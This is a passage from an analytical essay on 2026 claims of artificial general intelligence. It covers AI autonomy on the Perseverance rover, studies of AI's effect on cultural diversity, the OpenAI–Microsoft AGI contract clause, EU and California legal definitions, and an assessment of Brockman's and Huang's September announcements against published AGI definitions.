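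JPL's announcement says the route was made without input from human route planners, from the same images and data that planners use. Both statements are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of the ground-level photographs. It would be more accurate to say that Claude drafted the route and people edited it lightly. The engineers estimate that this method will halve planning time, which is plausible, but two drives are too few to establish it. The drives covered 456 metres in total, about 1% of the distance Perseverance had driven by then.

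Older and much narrower software had done most of the rover's autonomous work. AutoNav builds a map of the ground from pairs of images and steers around obstacles. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of all driving has been autonomous, but its breakdown shows that the rover avoided obstacles by itself for 75% of the distance and followed the path sent from Earth for 23%. The higher figure probably includes stretches where the rover mapped the ground but didn't act on the map. Anyone who quotes a percentage for autonomy should therefore say which decisions the machine was allowed to make.

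AEGIS chooses rocks for the rover's instruments to examine when scientists haven't seen pictures of a new site. It finds the outlines of rocks in an image, discards unsafe targets and ranks the rest by features such as size, shape and brightness. According to JPL, more than 93% of its choices in its first year on the older Curiosity rover were of the kind scientists preferred, against about 24% expected from pointing the instrument blindly. By May 2026 it had selected 293 targets for Perseverance. But the scientists decide which features matter, so AEGIS only applies their judgment of which rocks would be interesting.

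The Onboard Planner plays a similar role in scheduling. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, explain that until October 2023 the rover carried out activities at times fixed in advance on Earth, so it sat idle whenever one finished early. The planner now reschedules activities as conditions change. Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that it does this 16 times a day on average, and Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that it has raised scientific productivity by more than 10%. Scientists and engineers still request the activities.

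AEGIS runs on very modest hardware, a 133 MHz processor with 16 megabytes of memory, while Claude did its planning on Earth. Even a learned model much smaller than Claude can be too demanding for a rover's computer. In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained one to recognise slippery ground, which AutoNav can miss because it judges terrain mainly by shape. They measure slip by comparing how far the wheels have turned with how far the cameras show the rover has moved. If the wheels turn through 10 metres while the rover advances 4, the slip is 0.6. Given a good patch of ground and a bad one, the model tells them apart about 87% of the time, against 82% for the best earlier method. In tests with a similar rover on Earth, the model had to run on a separate, more powerful computer.

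The bottom of the table shows the biggest gap in a field claim. Maimone and colleagues describe a team of up to 60 engineers who keep the rover working and have faced some kinds of problems that nobody had planned for. The rover estimates its movement by tracking features in successive images, which has succeeded 99.83% of the time. In late 2024, it reached a 75-metre stretch of ground so featureless that it produced 42% of all such failures in the mission. After two drives stopped early, the planners turned off the usual protection and required only one successful estimate every 20 metres. They judged this safe because the ground was firm and the rover's designers had specified that it could free itself after 20 metres of spinning its wheels.

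Another fault first showed up as differences of less than a millimetre between calculations that should have been identical. The engineers traced it to at least 46 unreliable bits in the memory of an auxiliary processor and wrote software to avoid them. A current general model might be able to diagnose a fault like this. A fair test would use a fault that engineers had solved but not yet published, and give the model only the records from before the day they found the cause.

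### Culture

Culture is much harder to divide into jobs. A rough list includes making works, interpreting them, knowing many traditions, and changing what people value. General models do some of each. For example, they write stories and explain poems in many languages. But one influential argument holds that it is a mistake to ask whether they are good at culture the way a person is.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans made this argument in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025). People have always relied on what others have learned, and have invented ways of passing it on, from writing and print to internet search. Markets and bureaucracies also process information for large groups. A price, for example, compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which loses almost all the detail but lets strangers coordinate.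 The paper argues that large models belong in the same family, because training compresses an enormous body of human writing and pictures into something people can consult and recombine.

On this view, asking whether a model is more intelligent than a person is like asking whether a library is. Better questions would be who gains access to knowledge, who gets paid for it, and whether the model's summary of it omits important differences.

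The argument explains a model's cultural breadth well. A model can imitate both a sonnet and a sermon because people wrote sonnets and sermons, so a claim about that breadth should cover those people as well as the model. The argument is less convincing as a reason to deny that models have abilities of their own. Models have since helped prove new theorems on some of the most famous problems in mathematics, which no library has done. A model could also be a cultural technology and still do the tasks on someone's list, just as a company is a social technology and, on List and Pettit's account, can also be an agent with beliefs and aims.

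An experiment supports Farrell and his co-authors' worry about lost differences. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories were also more like one another, which testing them one at a time would not show. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, even though it made the collection less varied.

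Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) found something similar between countries in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They had 118 people from India and the United States write on cultural subjects, with or without automatic suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles and included answers such as pizza for a favourite food and Christmas for a favourite holiday.

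Models have also answered questions about everyday life better for some cultures than for others. *BLEnD* (Myung and colleagues, 2024) collected questions about topics such as food and festivals from 16 countries and regions in 13 languages. On short-answer questions, GPT-4 scored up to 57 percentage points higher for its best culture than for its worst, and it did better on cultures that are well represented online. For languages with little text, it often did better when asked in English than in the local language. The models tested are several generations old and the gap has probably narrowed, but a single average would hide any gap that remains, so a claim about human culture as a whole needs a separate score for each tradition.

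The historical ciphers solved in 2026 are the clearest recent success. AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) reports that people using general models had solved dozens of them that autumn. The engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that most of the list had been solved since mid-September. The solutions easily pass the third step of the procedure, since no one had the answers beforehand. As for the second step, people chose the documents and directed the work.

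Decipherment is unusual among cultural tasks because the solver can tell when the answer is right. A wrong key to a long message nearly always produces nonsense. After reading the general's letter, a historian still has to work out whether the writer was lying and why he used a cipher, and those answers can't be checked in the same way.

### Why culture has no agreed measure of success

Researchers can measure a lithium conductor's conductivity and check whether a rover reached its waypoint. People can argue about whether these are the right things to measure, but that doesn't change the results. In culture, judging a work also involves arguing about the standards, which change over time. *Moby-Dick* sold badly in Herman Melville's lifetime and became a classic about thirty years after his death. A panel of critics in 1851 would have rated it very differently from a panel in 1951, and it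 isn't obvious that either would have been mistaken.

How judges rate a poem can depend on how much poetry they have read and what they know about its origin. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery showed people poems by well-known poets and imitations by GPT-3.5. The readers, most of whom were not experts, correctly identified the author as human or machine 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the imitations higher. Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were easier to understand. People who were told that a poem was by AI gave it lower ratings. This may be more than prejudice, since readers can have good reason to care about a work's origin. Readers of a war diary, for example, would be right to feel cheated if it was not written by someone who was in the war.

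Influence isn't a good substitute for ratings. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, and found that the players' decisions improved after AlphaGo beat the best of them. Players took up moves that teachers used to warn against. In that sense a narrow program changed what a whole tradition valued, though it had no awareness of doing so. The printing press changed culture far more without being considered a cultural intelligence.

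AI's influence on taste also makes ratings unreliable. If people read a lot of AI prose and come to like its style, they will rate it higher even if the writing stays the same. Evaluators can still test specific cultural tasks, such as translation, decipherment or knowing what people eat at a given festival. But they can't test whether an AI is "superhuman at culture" as a whole until people agree on whose judgement counts, and people have never agreed on that for human artists.

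### Does breadth inside a field deserve the word "general"?

The word "general" can fairly describe a system that is broad within one field, as long as the field is named. "General within materials science" is a clear claim that distinguishes a system that predicts, makes and identifies compounds from one that only predicts them. The claim becomes misleading without the field's name, which is easily dropped when a headline summarizes a technical report.

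A claim about a whole field would also cover much more than it seems to. Materials scientists write grant applications, repair furnaces, train students, and answer reviewers who doubt that a compound is new. A system that did all of this unaided would be most of the way to AGI by many definitions. The claims companies make are easier to meet because they cover the part of a field that is least like other fields, such as proposing crystals or diagnosing written cases. Systems that do this are reasonable to build, but "superintelligence" in the whole field is the wrong name for them.

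### Would enough field claims add up to AGI?

Field claims met by different systems would together establish only the some-system reading, and only if no task fell between the fields.

The work these claims leave out matters more than the number of claims. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in each of 20 fields. If the missing 10% is different in each field, a system from one field might supply what another lacks. If it is the same in every field, adding a twenty-first won't fill the gap. The cases here suggest a shared gap, though they are too few to prove one. Outside chemists had to notice that a compound wasn't new, and engineers had to work out that a safety check could be relaxed on firm ground. Both groups had to realise that the usual procedure no longer suited the situation, a skill that isn't specific to any field.

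## Who may declare AGI, and the announcements of September 2026

Nobody has general authority to declare that AGI exists. For almost seven years, however, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tied a good deal of money to whether AGI existed, so the companies had to agree on who would decide and how.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The public definition of AGI, in OpenAI's charter, is far too vague to settle a dispute over money. The two companies changed the arrangement several times.

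| Version | Who would decide | Test | What AGI would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | Publicly, the charter's definition | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023, reported in 2024 | Not reported | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Not published | Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
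| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing in the published terms |

The Information revealed the $100 billion test in December 2024, when it described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The sum was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. The test therefore measured whether OpenAI could pay its investors in full, which has little to do with generality. A narrow system might earn the money by designing one very successful drug, while a general system might not if rivals sold something equally good. The test was also less precise than the figure suggests, because the systems needed only the "ability" to generate the profits, and somebody would have had to forecast whether they could.

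In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to Microsoft (2025), its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if they were AGI. The announcement didn't give the criteria the panel would use. A joint statement in February 2026 said only that the contractual definition and process hadn't changed.

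Two months later, the companies changed their agreement so that declaring AGI mattered much less. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published in April, its licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer has any effect. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, noting that the public documents contain no explanation of the change and no indication of whether the panel still has a role. Greg Brockman later supported Willison's reading when he told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

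Microsoft could have lost a great deal if OpenAI had declared AGI before April 2026, and it would have had strong reason to contest the declaration. By September, OpenAI's president could say that AGI had arrived without changing what either company owed the other.

### What the law counts as general

Governments also need to say which AI systems a law covers, but they can do so without deciding what AGI is. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built by other developers into a variety of products. It defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, and ChatGPT is a general-purpose system. An app that uses Astra only to translate menus would contain a general-purpose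 model but would not be a general-purpose system.

In practice, officials judge generality mostly by how a developer built the model. The Act's preamble says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained in the usual way on a large amount of data, should count as having significant generality. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a different rule of thumb, counting a model as general if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. They exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or modelling the weather, however much computing went into them.

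This is a much lower standard than AGI. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020, so it would meet the Commission's rule of thumb, although it was unreliable at arithmetic. The Act requires breadth and basic competence but doesn't compare models to people. It adds duties for models that may pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

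California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, takes a similar approach. It covers models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Regulators can estimate that number before a model's release, which they can't do with a verdict on AGI. However, a developer who finds a more efficient way to train could build a more capable model that stays under the limit.

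Neither law gives anyone the job of certifying AGI. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US government's review of Astra, which Brockman cited at the launch, was voluntary and was not a clearance. Europe had no check before release.

### Who wrote the definition, who profits and who may revise it

Aguilera Briones designed his framework for somebody who has to decide whether to adopt a definition of AGI as a public standard. It begins with five questions about the definition, each of which gets a mark of low, partial or high:

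- Can competent people turn it into a test and agree on the outcome?
- Does it require breadth, fixed before anyone sees the results?
- Does it say whether the system must act on its own?
- Does it specify the standard of comparison, such as the median adult or an expert?
- Will the same rule mean the same thing in a few years' time?

None of the definitions he examined got a high mark on all five. Chollet's definition and the one based on human psychological tests did best, with three high marks and two partial ones. The popular idea that an AI system is AGI once it beats people at many tasks did worst, with one partial mark and four low ones, largely because the person making the claim can choose the tasks.

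In a separate audit, Aguilera Briones examines who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. He doesn't score these answers or add them to the marks. He says an interest in the outcome doesn't make a definition false, but does affect whether the definition is fit to be a public standard. Keeping the audit separate from the marks is sensible, because the $100 billion test would have scored higher for measurability than many academic definitions, and a combined total could have hidden that it was written for investors.

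On his reading of the public record, OpenAI started with nearly all the power over the clause. It wrote the definition, had a stake in the verdict and would have made the decision. The panel moved part of that decision outside the company. He adds that Microsoft could renegotiate, whereas a country that adopts a foreign company's definition in its own laws usually has no say when the company revises it. He calls the ability to challenge, certify and revise such definitions "definitional sovereignty", and admits that he would benefit professionally if governments took up the idea.

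His criteria suit a body that must give a yes-or-no verdict but, as he acknowledges, are less suited to early warning, because a regulator worried about dangerous systems may reasonably prefer a rule that is sometimes triggered too early.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Its launch materials made no formal claim to AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. At the press briefing, however, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). AGI Society also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

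OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about opinion, and it may well be right. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said a few days earlier that AGI was at best very poorly defined and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term" (Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*).

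Brockman had been more specific in the spring. R&D World reports that he considered himself "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived. He expected AI to remain uneven, but to become able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. One can compare that standard with test results, but he didn't repeat it in September.

Huang's standards changed more. In 2023 he defined AGI as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and expected it within five years (*NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says AGI is here*, 2026). In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang replied. He added that Fridman had said a billion but "didn't say forever". He said an AI agent might make an app that a few billion people used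 for 50 cents before it went out of business (*From Jensen Huang*).

The sums work, since two billion people paying 50 cents each would bring in a billion dollars. But a brief craze isn't what most people would understand by growing and running a company, and Huang himself put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. (Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, credits the billion-dollar definition to Huang, but it was Fridman's.)

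On 26 August, in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang told investors that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", and called such milestones "kind of senseless". AGI "for many tasks" lacks the breadth that the word "general" was supposed to add. Eleven days later he announced on X, without the qualification, that AGI had arrived. He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way, according to ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026).

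### Astra against the main definitions

Since neither man named a test in September, AGI Society compared Astra with tests others had proposed. The table below compares Astra with the main definitions, using the scores that AGI Society and Business Standard report. "Not tested" means no published result covers enough of the definition to support a verdict.

| Definition or standard | Closest published evidence for Astra | Verdict |
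|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: goals in every computable environment | None, and no pass mark | Not tested |
| Chollet: efficiency at learning new skills | ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness | Not tested in full, and no pass mark |
| Morris and colleagues: median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | No comparison across most tasks | Not tested |
| OpenAI's charter: better than humans at most valuable work | Office tasks, 59.3%; automating workflows, 41.4% | Not tested |
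| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% on ten abilities | None; GPT-5 scored 57% | Not tested |
| Turing test | None; judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time | Not tested |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: breadth, even with poor reliability | Mathematics, computer use, office work and games | Met |
| Chen and co-authors: expert-level work in several fields | Research mathematics, 97.6%; Humanity's Last Exam, 57.2% | Met, on their reasoning |
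| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten hard tasks | Some evidence on two | Not met |
| Brockman, spring 2026: almost any intellectual task on a computer | Operating a computer, 72.6%; automating workflows, 41.4% | Not met |
| Huang, 2023: tests of normal human intelligence | Fewer moves than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Met |
| Fridman, March 2026: start and run a billion-dollar company | None | Not met |

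The verdict on the charter is the one OpenAI's critics and supporters are most likely to dispute. Astra succeeded on 41.4% of the workflows, but we can't say it is worse than human workers without knowing how they do on the same workflows. The tests also cover only a small part of paid work. Astra is better at working alone than GPT-5.6 Sol. It completed more of the computer tasks (72.6% against 65.7%) and took about 40 minutes on each instead of 75. That is progress towards "highly autonomous", but we don't know how much more is needed.

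Brockman's spring standard is easier to apply because it describes what AI can do without comparing it to people. A model that fails more than a quarter of the tasks on a test of computer use can't do "almost any" of them. He could fairly answer that the test is unusually hard if he also named the easier test he had in mind.

The three standards Astra meets don't show that AGI arrived in September. The people who proposed the first two thought earlier models had already met them. Huang's 2023 standard doesn't specify which tests count, so one could choose tests that earlier models had passed. Astra differed most clearly from its predecessors on ARC-AGI-3, but that test's designers say a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Brockman's refusal to pick a model therefore fits the evidence better than Huang's announcement.

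### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Four require an AI to follow a new film and know when to laugh, answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text, write short biographies without making things up, and write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. Three more require it to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, and turn any mathematical proof from the literature into a form that a computer can check. The last three require it to produce, with little or no human help, Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries.

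Astra has relevant results on two of the ten tasks. Its ARC-AGI-3 score is good evidence that it learns unfamiliar games quickly, but those games are small grid puzzles, and the task covers "almost any" video game. Astra also translated OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, which is only one example of the mathematical task, though a very hard one. It may be able to do some of the other tasks, but nobody has published a test of all ten.

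AGI Society notes that Marcus and Brundage considered success on eight of the ten tasks strong evidence of generality. Roytburg is wrong to present the list as things that a well-educated adult can do. Three of the tasks call for prize-winning work, so passing eight requires at least one book, screenplay or discovery of that calibre. Hardly any human would pass. An AI that passed would be very impressive, but one that failed could still have broad, roughly human-level ability.

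The list is also a better test because Marcus and Brundage published it in advance, with a deadline and money at stake. Neither can quietly choose new tasks after seeing what the models can do.

### Changing the unit

The verdicts so far are about Astra alone. Some change if the claim is about every model OpenAI has built, or about all AI systems.

| Entry | Astra | All OpenAI's models | All AI systems |
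|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Not tested | Met by GPT-4.5 | Met |
| Nobel-calibre discovery (Marcus and Brundage) | No evidence | Navier–Stokes, but staff steered the work | Also the Riemann hypothesis, but a mathematician steered the work |
| Checkable proofs (Marcus and Brundage) | One very hard proof | The same proof | Also the Riemann hypothesis |
| Revolutionary discoveries (Chen and co-authors' top tier) | No evidence | Arguably met | Arguably met |

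Only the entries that a single spectacular result can satisfy change. Whether the discoveries count toward Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks depends on how much help "little or no human involvement" allows. Even if they count in full, there is no published evidence that either larger unit has succeeded on eight of the ten.

Most of the other verdicts stay the same. Nobody has compared OpenAI's whole set of models with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, or all the world's AI with human workers on most valuable work. Including specialised systems would certainly add some tasks, such as predicting the paths of hurricanes, but those are a small part of what people are paid to do. A billion-dollar company built by an AI remains "a hypothetical", as the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg, whichever system is meant.

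Huang's post named Astra, so it can't be defended as a claim about a larger unit, such as a group of models. Brockman's phrase "the AGI era" is vague enough to cover larger units, and the Navier–Stokes proof would be fair evidence for a claim about OpenAI's models as a group. But he would then have to drop the suggestion that one of three successive models crossed the threshold by itself.

### What was wrong with the announcements

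The most basic error was announcing a result without naming a test. If AGI might have come with the previous model, this one or the next, no failure by Astra could show that Brockman was wrong. The lack of a test also made it easy for people to argue about different things. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and described spending three hours supervising GPT-5.6, the model Astra had just replaced, while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. His complaint may also apply to Astra, but someone would have to try the same task with Astra to find out.

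Huang also settled on a threshold after seeing what the technology could do. When Fridman asked about a company, Huang picked the easiest reading of the question and declared that AI had passed. Critics can make the same mistake in the other direction by adding a requirement whenever a model meets the last one. Changing a test can be fair, since a benchmark that every model passes is no longer informative. Under Aguilera Briones's rule, a change should apply only to future results and leave the old ones interpretable.

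Both men were also judging a product in which their companies had a large financial interest. Nvidia sells the chips, and Huang told investors in August that his only regret about investing in AI labs was not doing it sooner and on a larger scale. That month Nvidia guaranteed part of the construction of a large data-centre site in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years, according to Jon Peddie Research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially in June to sell its shares to the public. These interests are a good reason to give both men's word very little weight and look at the scores instead, though they don't make the claims false. Marcus also has a stake, since he has a bet and his reputation on the opposite answer.

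Investors as a group might be a better judge, because they lose money by being too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. When markets reopened after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. Halperin thinks share prices reflect too many things to be useful here and prefers real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should raise real rates by about a point. Astra's release barely moved real rates, and the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. Bond investors therefore don't seem to expect explosive economic growth soon, but this is weak evidence about AGI, because growth also depends on how quickly employers adopt the technology.
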